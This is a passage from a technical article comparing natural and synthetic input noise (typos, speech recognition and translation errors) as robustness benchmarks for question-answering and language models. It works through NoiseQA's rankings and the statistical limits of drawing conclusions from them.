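| Misplaced or missing space | 13% | only through swaps | 0% |

MulTypo's mix of slips is close to the real one, except that it has too many wrong letters. NoiseQA's program produces only wrong letters, which account for 3 of the 31 real slips. The sample is small, and people may have corrected some kinds of slip more often than others before posting. Still, it suggests that a program that only substitutes neighbouring keys leaves out most of the slips people make when typing.

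MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which also makes its errors less realistic. A person can easily type 1990 for 1980, and a natural test set will contain some errors of this kind. Zhao and colleagues protected numbers so that their scores would measure robustness to typos and not the effect of a changed quantity.

### Realism checks

Researchers have asked people to judge whether errors look real. In Si and colleagues' test, two judges preferred human errors to random homophones 87.5% of the time for keyboard input and 86.3% of the time for speech.

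These figures show that the automatic errors were easy to tell apart from human ones, but the automatic method was crude. For example, it changed only the second character of the word for "virus", whereas a typist would more likely have picked the wrong word entirely. A program that imitated the input software's list of suggestions might have produced much more realistic errors.

Zhao and colleagues' test of MulTypo had at least 15 judges per language. The keyboard rules made its typos seem significantly more natural in 11 of 12 languages, all except Arabic. There are three reasons for caution:

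- The judges saw no typos that people had made, so we don't know what share of real typos they would have accepted.
- The instructions gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural typos. This is the feature that separated MulTypo from its rival, so the wording may have steered the judges towards it.
- More than half of the judges for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian were not native speakers.

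Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge and got similar results. But the model received the same instructions, so the similar results do not remove the concern about how those instructions were worded.

Neither study shows whether people can tell a good generator's typos from human ones. Si and colleagues compared human errors with those from a weak generator, and Zhao and colleagues compared errors from a better generator with those from a weak one.

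### Answerability checks

An error can look natural and still make a question impossible to answer. Wu and colleagues checked for this in 210 cases where at least one model was right on the original passage and wrong on the edited one. Two people judged whether a reader could still find the correct answer, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 86% of the cases answerable. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the other 14%, or about 29 cases, the edit had made the question unanswerable even though the answer's exact words were still in the passage, so searching for the answer string is not a sufficient check. The share of unanswerable questions in the full test set is probably lower, because this sample included only cases where a model failed.

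Ravichander and colleagues found similar problems when they read questions that BERT had answered correctly in clean form but incorrectly in noisy form. Of 50 that had gone through speech recognition, 28% had become meaningless. Of 100 that had been translated from Hindi, 10% had reversed who did what to whom. For example, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?", which has a different answer. These cases belong in an estimate of how often users will get a wrong answer, but they are not evidence that the question-answering model is fragile.

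Spoilt items can also distort a ranking of models by how much their scores drop. Suppose that 5% of a test's items, chosen at random, become unanswerable. A model with a clean score of 90 loses about 4.5 points on them and a model with a clean score of 60 loses about 3, however robust either model is, so the stronger model appears more fragile. If both the natural and the synthetic version contain spoilt items, the two sets of drops will agree partly for this reason.

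### Which studies scored models on both versions

In READIN, Si and colleagues scored their models only on clean text and human errors. They used the automatic homophone errors in the realism check and to train some models, but not to test any. Their data and code are public, so another team could create a synthetic version of the test by running a homophone program on the same items. This could provide a valuable second comparison of natural and synthetic rankings, because READIN has more items than NoiseQA.

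The other studies have gaps as well:

| Study | Natural test version | Synthetic version of the same items | Models scored on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues | retyped, spoken and translated | yes | 4 |
| Si and colleagues | retyped and spoken | no, used in training only | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | revised passages | no, used in training only | 0 |
| Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues | none, transplanted errors for two datasets | no, used for the third dataset | 0 |
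| Zhao and colleagues | none, transplanted errors | yes | 1, on transplanted errors |

Of these five, only NoiseQA allows a direct comparison of rankings, and it includes only four models. Zhao and colleagues put errors from WikiTypo and MulTypo into the same items, but they tested only one model on both kinds of error, so their results can't be used to compare rankings.

### A checklist for paired test sets

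Someone building a new comparison can avoid most of these problems at the design stage.

1. Use the same items in every version. If an item has to be removed from one version, remove it from all of them.
2. Alter only the text that a user would enter, and alter the same part in every version.
3. Have at least two people retype every item, and keep their versions separate.
4. Record keystrokes and let the typists correct themselves. The log then provides two natural versions, one with every slip and one with only the slips that the typist left in.
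5. Collect some text that people composed themselves, to find out which errors of ignorance the retyped version lacks.
6. For speech and translation, use the same recogniser or translation program in both versions, and match the accents or source languages.
7. Set the program's mix of errors from a separate sample of human typing, not from the test items. Run it with several random seeds, since one run is only one draw of the errors.
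8. Make a clean control version for each change of format, such as lost punctuation or capitals.
9. Show judges human and synthetic errors at the same noise level, without telling them what a natural error looks like.
10. Have people answer a random sample of items from every version, including the clean one. A sample of the models' failures cannot show how many items are spoilt overall.
11. Do not choose items because a particular model failed on them.
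12. Publish the altered texts as well as the code, so that others can score new models on exactly the same errors.

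## Matching how much noise there is and where it falls

Synthetic and natural versions of a test can produce different drops in score just because one contains more errors. NoiseQA shows this in both directions. The table gives the average F1 loss across the four question-answering models that Ravichander and colleagues tested, alongside the error rates of the questions.

| Version | Word error rate | Character error rate | Mean F1 lost | F1 lost per point of word error | F1 lost per point of character error |
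|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, synthetic | 23.93% | 4.11% | 11.1 | 0.46 | 2.69 |
| Keyboard, natural | 7.42% | 1.78% | 2.4 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| Speech, synthetic | 16.61% | 3.96% | 5.3 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| Speech, natural | 30.67% | 12.96% | 13.9 | 0.45 | 1.07 |

Taken at face value, the synthetic version overstates the harm from typing errors by a factor of 4.6 and understates the harm from speech recognition errors by a factor of 2.6. In both cases, the version with more errors did more harm.

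Ravichander and colleagues call the keyboard program's error rate a design decision and note that a practitioner can set it to imitate the expected natural noise or to create a harder stress test. They could not set the error rate for speech this way, and the clear synthetic voice was easier to recognise than a human voice.

### Adjusting for the noise level

The simplest adjustment is to divide the F1 lost by the word error rate. For the keyboard, synthetic errors then lower F1 by 0.46 points per point of word error and natural errors by 0.32, so the gap shrinks from 4.6-fold to about 1.4-fold. If the program altered about 8% of words instead of 25%, it would match the natural error rate of 7.42%, and the synthetic errors would lower F1 by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the natural ones. The difference in noise level therefore accounts for most of the original 8.7-point gap. For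 speech, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 2.6-fold to 1.4-fold.

The result depends on whether noise is measured by word error or character error. Per point of character error, synthetic keyboard errors are twice as harmful as natural ones, and synthetic speech errors are slightly more harmful than natural ones, though they are less harmful per point of word error. The keyboard results differ between the two units because the program changes one letter in each word it alters, while the typists' errors average about 1.4 character edits per altered word. This estimate comes from comparing the two error rates and counts a swap of two letters as two edits. An analyst should therefore report the adjustment in both units.

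NoiseQA's published translation results cannot be adjusted this way. The word error rates are 29.36% for the synthetic version and 43.34% for the natural one, but Ravichander and colleagues do not say whether the natural figure covers all ten languages or only German. Their F1 scores for the four models are for German alone. This matters because BERT lost 4.7 F1 on questions translated from German and 13.6 on those translated from Thai. The German error rate can be calculated from the released questions, but word error rate is a poor measure of translation noise because it counts harmless rewording. For example, "What has a Lama decided to do?" has one wrong word in seven but means the same as the original.

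### Why a straight line is only a first step

Dividing a drop in score by an error rate assumes that every additional error lowers the score by the same amount. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested four older models with a maximum of one to four edits per input. Character edits lowered BERT's accuracy at judging the sentiment of movie reviews by 17.4 points when one edit was allowed and 21.3 points when four were. The average drop per allowed edit therefore fell from 17.4 points to 5.3. If these were two separate benchmarks, an analyst comparing those averages would conclude that the errors in one were about three times as harmful as those in the other, although the same programs made both.

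In newer models, losses are closer to proportional to the noise level. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, put typos into 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Their 12 open models lost an average of 1.6, 3.9 and 6.1 points. If losses were exactly proportional to the typo rate, the 10% result would imply a loss of 8.0 points at 50%. The adjustment is therefore reasonable between similar noise levels and less reliable between distant ones. Zhao and colleagues also saw scores keep falling as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, and *Brittlebench* reports losses of several points from typos and spacing changes. These losses cannot be compared with a drop caused by natural errors unless the noise levels are known.

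Some losses do not depend on the number of wrong words. BERT, for example, lost 5.1 F1 to missing punctuation, which affects human and synthetic speech alike. It lost 7.6 F1 on synthetic speech and 17.5 on natural speech. Subtracting 5.1 from each leaves 2.5 and 12.4, which raises the ratio of natural to synthetic loss from 2.3 to 4.9. The two kinds of loss may not simply add up, but loss here is clearly not proportional to the number of wrong words.

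Missing punctuation may also inflate the error rate. The recogniser's output "what has a llama determined to do" has one wrong word in seven if capitals and punctuation are ignored, and three in seven if they are counted. Ravichander and colleagues do not say which rule they used.

Two versions with the same error rate can spread their errors differently. Ten errors in ten questions could mean one in each question or all ten in a single, unreadable question. In NoiseQA, the typists changed only 51.6% of the questions, so the average loss of 2.4 F1 across all questions means a loss of about 4.6 on the ones they changed. A program that alters each word with a probability of 25% leaves only 6% of ten-word questions intact (0.75 to the power of 10). At 8%, it would leave 43% intact, much closer to the typists' 48%.

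### Where the errors fall

An error in an important word does more damage than one in a word the model can do without. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by adding keyboard errors to particular kinds of words and measuring BERT's F1:

- Altering every function word, which they defined as conjunctions, pronouns and articles, cost 6.7 points.
- Altering every content word, which they limited to nouns and adjectives, cost 11.7 points.
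- Inserting common misspellings from Wikipedia into questions that contained a commonly misspelled word cost 6.1 points.

The first two results suggest that content words matter more, probably because they help the model find the right part of the passage. However, Ravichander and colleagues do not report how many words each test altered, so the results do not show how much each altered word lowers the score. Random keyboard errors in about a quarter of all words lowered BERT's score by 11.0 points, nearly as much as errors in every noun and adjective. A comparison therefore has to match both the number of altered words and their type.

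The misspelling result needs more caution because the reported drop seems to compare scores on two different sets of questions. BERT scored 78.6 on misspelled versions of 2,716 questions, but the paper doesn't give its clean score on those questions. The reported drop of 6.1 points equals the difference from BERT's clean score on the 1,190 questions in the main test set. If the larger set came from the full SQuAD development set, where BERT scored 88.75, the real drop could be closer to 10 points.

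Rules meant to keep a test fair also affect where errors fall. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a French benchmark whose keyboard program, like MulTypo, never changes numbers or the first letter of a word. It also skips words of fewer than four letters and rejects typos that spell another common word. These rules help keep the questions answerable, but they leave most short function words unchanged and exclude slips such as *if* for *of*, which Ravichander and colleagues found in real questions. A synthetic test with such rules could match the natural word error rate exactly while damaging quite different words.

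### When the ranking depends on the noise level

Plotting a model's score against the noise level gives a curve. If one model starts higher but loses accuracy faster than another, their curves can cross, and the better model then depends on how much noise the benchmark contains. This happened with three of the models that Kodavali and Singh tested on MMLU:

| Words with typos | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B |
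|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.65 | 68.02 | 61.75 |
| 10% | 65.89 | 66.22 | 60.95 |
| 30% | 61.99 | 63.41 | 59.42 |
| 50% | 58.05 | 60.89 | 58.33 |

Phi has the highest score on clean text and the lowest when half the words contain typos. At that noise level it trails Gemma by 0.28 points, which is too little to show that Gemma is better. Kodavali and Singh generated their data with three random seeds, and the MMLU scores had standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 1 point. The 6.9-point lead that Phi lost is much larger than that variation.

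If the curves are roughly straight, they cross at

noise level = difference in clean scores / difference in points lost per 1% of words altered

Over the full range, Phi loses 0.212 points for each 1% of words altered, Llama 0.143 and Gemma 0.068. Phi therefore falls behind Llama at about 9% and behind Gemma at about 48%. If users made typos at the rate of NoiseQA's typists, about 7% of words, Phi would be practically tied with Llama and well ahead of Gemma. A benchmark that altered half the words would misleadingly show Phi behind Llama and practically tied with Gemma.

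The noise level affects rankings by drop more than rankings by score. Across all 12 models, Kendall's tau between the results at 10% and 50% noise is 0.91 for scores but 0.69 for drops. The drops agree less even though the program, questions and models are the same and both drops are measured from the same clean score, which tends to raise the agreement. A natural and a synthetic benchmark could disagree about as much just because their noise levels are very different.

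Some changes in ranking are too small to count as real reversals. In Moradi and Samwald's sentiment test, ELMo, the oldest design, came last on clean text, first with one character edit, and last again with two or more. But at each noise level, all four models scored within about 2 points of each other, so the edits mostly erased the clean-text ranking without establishing a new one.

The French benchmark has the opposite pattern. Yu and colleagues tested six models at two noise levels, and the models ranked in the same order by accuracy on clean text and at both levels. Their order by drop in accuracy changed, and Gemma-3-27B went from the fourth-smallest drop at the low level to the smallest at the high level. However, only two of the 12 drops were statistically significant, so this change could easily be chance.

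Heavy noise produces differences between models that are large enough to measure with a modest number of items, but the resulting ranking may not hold at the level of noise that users produce. Realistic noise avoids that problem, but the drops it causes are small, so measuring them reliably takes many more items.

### A matching procedure

The following steps apply to a test that already has clean and natural versions.

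1. Measure the natural noise level. Align each natural item with its clean version and record the share of words altered, the word error rate and the character error rate, with and without capitals and punctuation. Count the altered words in each item as well, to see how the errors cluster.
2. Record which words the errors hit. Separate function words, content words, names and numbers, and note their lengths.
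3. Record the types of edit, such as missing, extra, wrong and swapped letters, and the number of edits per altered word.
4. Set the program to match these figures, then measure the text it produces. Yu and colleagues aimed to put keyboard typos in 5% and 10% of words and report that they reached 5.00% and 10.14%. A program that often rejects its own edits could fall well short of its target.
5. Create several noise levels, for example half the natural level, the natural level, twice that level and a much higher stress level. Keep all the errors from each level in the next one up, as Yu and colleagues did, so that a change in score comes from the added errors and not from a new choice of words.
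6. Repeat every level with several random seeds. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that typos cost one model 1.3 points and a similar-sized one 6.9, but warns against generalising the low figure because it came from a single seed.
7. Plot every model's synthetic scores as a curve and mark its natural score at the measured natural noise level. Report the rank agreement with the natural version at each synthetic level, for both scores and drops.
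8. Estimate the uncertainty by redrawing the items many times, keeping all versions of an item together. Questions about the same passage should also stay together, because their results are not independent.

If the natural score is far from the synthetic curve, three more synthetic versions can help explain why. The first changes as many words in each item as the typist did, but picks them at random. The second also matches the types of word the typist changed. The third changes exactly the same words as the typist. If the gap disappears only in the third version, the placement of the errors caused it. If the gap remains even then, the cause is probably the form of the errors.

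These diagnostic versions copy information from the natural test, so they cannot show whether a program could replace natural data. Testing that requires settings drawn from a separate sample of human typing.

A speech recogniser's error rate can't be set directly, so the analyst has to change the audio. Using several accents or adding background noise can raise the word error rate to the natural level. Accent alone can have a large effect. Across NoiseQA's eight synthetic voices, BERT's F1 ranged from 70.6 with a British female voice to 77.4 with an American one.

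## A worked comparison with NoiseQA

NoiseQA is an early direct test of whether natural and synthetic errors rank models alike. The four question-answering systems that Ravichander and colleagues tested date from 2017 to 2019, and all of them answer by picking out a stretch of the passage. BiDAF is the oldest. BiDAF-ELMo adds word representations that take account of the surrounding sentence. BERT learned from a large body of text before its training on questions, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training. These are their F1 scores:

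| Model | Clean | Keyboard, synthetic | Keyboard, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 57.78 | 68.33 | 66.39 | 57.64 | 68.01 | 66.90 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 63.80 | 73.32 | 70.30 | 62.49 | 70.05 | 71.06 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 73.64 | 81.84 | 77.02 | 67.13 | 79.08 | 79.98 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 76.97 | 83.37 | 81.38 | 73.61 | 80.93 | 82.13 |

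RoBERTa comes first in all six noisy columns, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF. The order is the same under exact match, a stricter score that credits only answers identical to a correct one. Kendall's tau between the natural and synthetic scores is therefore 1.0 for every interface. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic noise sets "could act as a proxy for model selection".

### What the clean scores already settle

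The clean scores put BERT slightly ahead of RoBERTa, so their tau with the natural noisy scores is 0.67. The synthetic scores have a higher tau, as they should if the synthetic benchmark is useful. The reversal is also consistent, since RoBERTa beat BERT with all eight synthetic voices, with all four people who read a smaller sample aloud, and on questions translated from all ten languages.

However, this improvement over the clean scores comes from a single pair of models. BERT's clean lead is 0.24 F1 and five exact answers out of 1,190. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) estimates the smallest improvement that a test set could detect 80% of the time. For SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that NoiseQA draws on, it was 0.56 points with 8,862 questions. The detectable gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so with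 1,190 questions it would be about 1.5 points, far more than BERT's lead.

The lead disappears on a larger clean test. On the full SQuAD development set of about 10,000 questions, the four models scored 77.82, 80.68, 88.75 and 89.93, with RoBERTa on top. This is the same order as in the noisy columns, so choosing a model by its clean score on the larger set would have led to the same choice as using synthetic typos.

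The other pairs were unlikely to change rank. Apart from BERT and RoBERTa, the closest models on clean text are BiDAF and BiDAF-ELMo, which are 3.42 points apart. Natural keyboard errors lowered the models' scores by 1.05 to 3.63 points, so the drops differed by at most 2.58 points, which is too little to close that gap.

The perfect tau for noisy scores is weak evidence, because the rankings would often match even if the drops were shuffled. If we randomly reassigned the four natural keyboard drops among the models, then separately did the same with the four synthetic drops, the two sets of noisy scores would still rank the models identically 37.5% of the time. The figure is 35% for speech and 50% for translation. Two completely random orderings of the four models would match only 4% of the time.

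### Ranking the drops

The drops in F1 are a better test. The figures below are calculated from the published F1 scores. NoiseQA reports the average keyboard drops but does not rank the models by drop.

| Model | Keyboard, synthetic | Keyboard, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 14.18 | 3.63 | 5.57 | 14.32 | 3.95 | 5.06 |
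| BiDAF-ELMo | 11.58 | 2.06 | 5.08 | 12.89 | 5.33 | 4.32 |
| BERT | 11.02 | 2.82 | 7.64 | 17.53 | 5.58 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 7.45 | 1.05 | 3.04 | 10.81 | 3.49 | 2.29 |
| Tau, natural against synthetic | 0.67 | | 1.00 | | 0.33 | |

Four models make six pairs. For the keyboard, the count is:

| Pair | Larger synthetic drop | Larger natural drop | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF and BiDAF-ELMo | BiDAF, by 2.60 | BiDAF, by 1.57 | yes |
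| BiDAF and BERT | BiDAF, by 3.16 | BiDAF, by 0.81 | yes |
| BiDAF and RoBERTa | BiDAF, by 6.73 | BiDAF, by 2.58 | yes |
| BiDAF-ELMo and BERT | BiDAF-ELMo, by 0.56 | BERT, by 0.76 | no |
| BiDAF-ELMo and RoBERTa | BiDAF-ELMo, by 4.13 | BiDAF-ELMo, by 1.01 | yes |
| BERT and RoBERTa | BERT, by 3.57 | BERT, by 1.77 | yes |

Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. For speech, all six pairs agree. For translation, BiDAF has a smaller synthetic drop than both BERT and BiDAF-ELMo but a larger natural drop than either, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

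The taus change with the scoring rule. Under exact match they are 0.33 for the keyboard, 0.67 for speech and 0.33 for translation. Dividing each drop by the clean score leaves all three F1 taus unchanged. RoBERTa has the smallest drop in every column under both F1 and exact match.

NoiseQA's main speech results use an American male synthetic voice, but Ravichander and colleagues also publish scores for seven others. With six of the eight voices, the drops rank in the same order as with the human recordings. With the Australian and British male voices, tau falls to 0.67 because BiDAF-ELMo loses slightly more than BiDAF, by 0.69 and 0.11 points respectively. The agreement for speech therefore holds across voices, except for the order of the two BiDAF models.

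### The sampling error of a drop

The one reversal for the keyboard depends on gaps of 0.56 and 0.76 points. An analyst can't tell whether gaps of that size are meaningful without knowing how much a drop would vary across different sets of questions.

Exact match makes the calculation simple. Let *b* be the share of questions that the model gets right in the clean version and wrong in the noisy one, and let *c* be the share that goes from wrong to right. Each question then adds +1, −1 or 0 to the loss. The average is *b* − *c*, which is the drop, and the average of the squares is *b* + *c*. The variance of the drop over *n* questions is therefore

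(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*

The published scores give *b* − *c* for each model but not *b* and *c* separately. If *b* were 5% and *c* were 2%, the drop would be 3 points, which is within the range of 1.43 to 3.61 points that the models lost to natural keyboard errors under exact match. The variance would be (0.07 − 0.0009) / 1,190, and the standard error would be its square root, 0.76 points.

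With these values, the drop itself is clearly statistically significant. About 60 questions go from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard way to compare two sets of paired right-or-wrong answers, divides the square of the difference between these two counts by their sum. The result is about 15, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

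Ranking two models by their drops is harder because both drops have sampling error. If these sampling errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the drops is 0.76 × √2 = 1.08 points. The same typo may affect both models, though, and if their changes correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 0.76 points. On natural errors, the drops for BERT and BiDAF-ELMo differ by 0.76 points, which is at most about one standard error in either case.

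The evidence for the synthetic gap is weaker still. The measured gap is 0.56 points, and synthetic keyboard errors change more answers, so each drop has a larger standard error. If *b* is 15% and *c* is 4%, the standard error is 1.22 points for one drop and between 1.2 and 1.7 points for a gap.

These figures are only approximate because F1 gives partial credit. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that formulas for right-or-wrong scores tend to overstate the standard error of an F1 score. The gap between the two models also depends on the scoring rule. Under exact match, BERT loses 43 answers to natural keyboard errors and BiDAF-ELMo loses 22, a gap of 1.76 points, or between 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors. This is more suggestive of a real difference on natural errors, but a genuine reversal also requires a real gap on synthetic errors, and that gap is still only 0.67 points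 under exact match.

For the two translation reversals, the F1 gaps are 0.38 and 0.74 points in the natural version and 1.63 and 1.38 in the synthetic one. All four are too small to be convincing with 1,190 questions.

The same caution applies to the five pairs that agree. With a standard error of 1.08, the gap between two models on natural keyboard errors has to exceed about 2.1 points to be significant, and only the gap between BiDAF and RoBERTa does. The evidence is stronger for some of the speech gaps. BERT loses 6.7 points more than RoBERTa to natural speech recognition errors, which is more than three standard errors if about a quarter of BERT's answers change from right to wrong and a few change from wrong to right.

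### Errors the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the questions are independent, but NoiseQA's questions come in groups. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), which introduced XQuAD, took five paragraphs from each of 48 Wikipedia articles, with about five questions per paragraph, or 25 per article. If a paragraph is hard for a model, the model may get several questions about it wrong.

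Miller shows how to correct the standard error for such groups and names SQuAD among the tests that need it. In his examples, the correction multiplied the standard error of a score by 3 on the reading test DROP and by 1.1 on another, RACE-H. The correction should be smaller for a drop in score than for the score itself, because a hard paragraph is hard in both versions, so much of its effect cancels. If the changes within a paragraph correlate at 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.76 to about 0.90.

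NoiseQA shows how unreliable a small sample can be. Four people read the same 100 questions aloud. For three of them, BiDAF scored higher than BiDAF-ELMo, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. On the recordings of all 1,190 questions, BiDAF-ELMo was ahead by 4.9 points. Because the four readers shared the same questions, one unrepresentative sample could explain all three reversals.

Training adds another source of error. Ravichander and colleagues report results for only one trained version of each model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different random starting values and different orderings of the training text. On SQuAD, the original BERT scored lower than all 25, perhaps partly because its training setup differed slightly. NoiseQA's results therefore describe four particular models, and another copy of BERT might have had a different drop in score.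 This matters to someone who wants to know whether RoBERTa's training method makes models more robust, but not to someone choosing between those exact models.

NoiseQA also reports two different F1 scores for BERT on synthetic keyboard errors, 73.64 in the main results and 74.43 in an appendix. Ravichander and colleagues do not explain the difference in the conference version either. Using the higher score would not change any ranks, but the 0.79-point difference between the two scores is larger than the 0.56-point gap that produces the keyboard reversal.

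### What four models can show

The biggest problem is that there are only four models, which more questions would not fix. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. If the natural and synthetic drops were unrelated, their orders would match perfectly 1 time in 24, or 4.2% of the time, and would be exact opposites just as often. Even perfect agreement therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2/24 = 0.083, so no result from four models can reach the usual 5% threshold.

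The lower taus are much more likely to arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 give a tau of 0.67 or more and 9 give 0.33 or more. Combining the three interfaces does not solve this problem, because they use the same models and questions and so are not independent tests.

The keyboard result is fragile. Removing just BERT or just BiDAF-ELMo raises tau to 1.0, while removing just BiDAF or just RoBERTa lowers it to 0.33.

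Switching to a correlation that uses the size of the drops does not help much. The Pearson correlation between the natural and synthetic keyboard drops is 0.93, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 1.00. With the standard errors assumed above, the reliability of the drops is about 0.52 for the natural version and 0.81 for the synthetic one, so the correlation should not exceed about 0.65. Chance and the shared clean scores could both have pushed it above that ceiling, and the assumed errors may be too large.

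*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of how models perform in European languages, calculated tau over five models and called the values "descriptive rather than significant". NoiseQA's taus also come from a small sample of models, so the same description fits them.

### How to run a paired bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates sampling error by redrawing questions from the test set many times. Miller considers it unnecessary for an average, where a formula will do, but allows it for more complicated statistics, and tau is one. It also works with F1. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) notes that earlier researchers recommended a paired bootstrap for language tasks because it works with any performance measure.

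For NoiseQA, it would work as follows:

1. Run every model on the clean, natural and synthetic versions, and save its score on each question.
2. Draw 48 articles at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Take all the questions from each article drawn.
3. Keep each question's scores together, across all versions and all models. This is what makes the bootstrap paired.
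4. Recalculate the drops and their tau on the redrawn questions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the taus gives an approximate confidence interval.
6. For each pair of models, record how often the natural and synthetic drops put them in the same order.

Step 6 is more informative than the interval when there are few models. For example, it would show whether BERT and BiDAF-ELMo swap ranks in nearly every repetition or in about half of them.

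The analyst may also calculate the two drops on separate halves of the test so that they share no clean score. In that case, the analyst has to split the articles before redrawing them. Otherwise, copies of the same article could end up in both halves, and the two drops would share errors again.

The intervals need some care because redrawing adds sampling error to scores that already contain some, so the redrawn taus tend to be lower than the observed one. When the observed value is close to 1, the redrawn values can hardly exceed it. For example, *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company, compared the order of 12 models on its benchmark with their order on real changes. It found a Spearman's rho of 0.92, which was also the upper end of the bootstrap interval.

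A bootstrap over questions also can't support conclusions about models outside the test. Resampling the models as well would fix this in a large study, but with only four models, a sample drawn with replacement includes all four only 9% of the time. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap resamples training runs together with test items, which helps when there are several trained copies of each model.

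*RehearsalBench* includes two other checks that a typo study could copy. A permutation test that shuffled the models' scores on real changes 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0002. Leaving out two influential items lowered rho from 0.92 to 0.73, so a good part of the agreement depended on them. In a typo study, the analyst could leave out one article or one typist at a time.

Running this analysis on NoiseQA requires no new typing, because Ravichander and colleagues have published the natural and synthetic questions for all three interfaces. Their repository lists no model answers, so someone would have to run the models again and could add newer ones.

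### What more models and more questions would buy

The number of models determines how high tau must be before chance is an unlikely explanation:

| Models | Pairs | Smallest tau significant at 5%, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | none |
| 5 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.33 |

Ten models are therefore enough to detect strong agreement, which fits the minimum that Perlitz and colleagues recommend, but not enough to measure it precisely. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for fifteen unrelated models and describes this as enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. Distinguishing moderate from strong agreement requires more than fifteen models. The thresholds also test only whether there is any agreement.

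More questions make the drops themselves more precise. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect a gap 80% of the time at the 5% level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per question / gap²

If 5% of answers again go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, detecting a 2-point gap between two models' natural drops requires about 1,400 questions when the models' changes correlate at 0.5, and 2,700 when they are uncorrelated. Detecting a 0.76-point gap, like the one between BERT and BiDAF-ELMo, requires about 9,400 questions in the first case and 18,800 in the second. People would have to retype at least eight times as many questions as they did for NoiseQA, and the second case requires more questions than the SQuAD development set contains.

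A test set of 1,190 questions can reliably detect gaps of about 2.1 to 3.0 points. That is enough to separate very fragile models from very robust ones, but not to rank ten models with similar drops.

Both kinds of growth are necessary. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables, derives how closely two independent benchmarks of the same size should agree. As the benchmarks grow, the expected disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the two models hardest to tell apart. *STRABLE* measures size in datasets, but the reasoning also applies to questions. Adding models to a comparison usually creates more close pairs, so a study with twenty models and 1,190 questions would have a well-measured but low tau. To interpret such a result, the analyst needs the benchmark's reliability, which *BenchBrowser* (2026) measures as the tau between two random samples of the same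 benchmark.

### Seven versions of BERT

NoiseQA contains a second comparison that bears on the proxy claim. Ravichander and colleagues tried six ways of making BERT more robust and scored each on both kinds of noise. Two of them repair the question by replacing words that do not occur in the passage with the most similar word that does. One repairs only names and the other only nouns and adjectives. The other four retrain BERT on questions with synthetic keyboard, speech or translation noise, or with all three. Here are the F1 scores for the keyboard:

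| Version of BERT | Clean | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.66 | 74.43 | 81.84 |
| Repairs names | 84.78 | 75.31 | 82.22 |
| Repairs nouns and adjectives | 84.77 | 74.34 | 82.60 |
| Trained on keyboard noise | 83.89 | 78.83 | 82.22 |
| Trained on speech noise | 83.41 | 76.65 | 82.43 |
| Trained on translation noise | 83.17 | 72.29 | 81.05 |
| Trained on all three | 80.64 | 77.63 | 78.55 |

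The synthetic-noise and natural-noise scores rank 10 of the 21 pairs in the same order and 10 in opposite orders. The remaining pair is tied on natural noise, so tau is 0. The clean scores predict the natural-noise order better, with a tau of 0.48. Calculated the same way, tau between the two noisy scores is 0.52 for speech and −0.05 for translation. However, one row lists identical scores for synthetic speech and synthetic translation, which may be a copying error.

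Most of these disagreements mean little, because six of the seven natural keyboard scores lie within 1.6 points of each other. The synthetic scores also favour some versions unfairly, because Ravichander and colleagues used the synthetic sets for tuning and trained one version on the same kind of keyboard error that the synthetic test contains. On natural errors, the version with the highest synthetic score was only 0.38 points below the best version.

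One disagreement is large, though. Training on all three kinds of noise raised BERT's score by 3.20 points on synthetic keyboard errors and lowered it by 3.29 on natural ones. Under exact match, the differences are +2.60 and −3.28 points. If the two versions of the model disagree on about 15% of questions, the standard error of each difference is about 1.1 points, so both differences are probably not due to chance.

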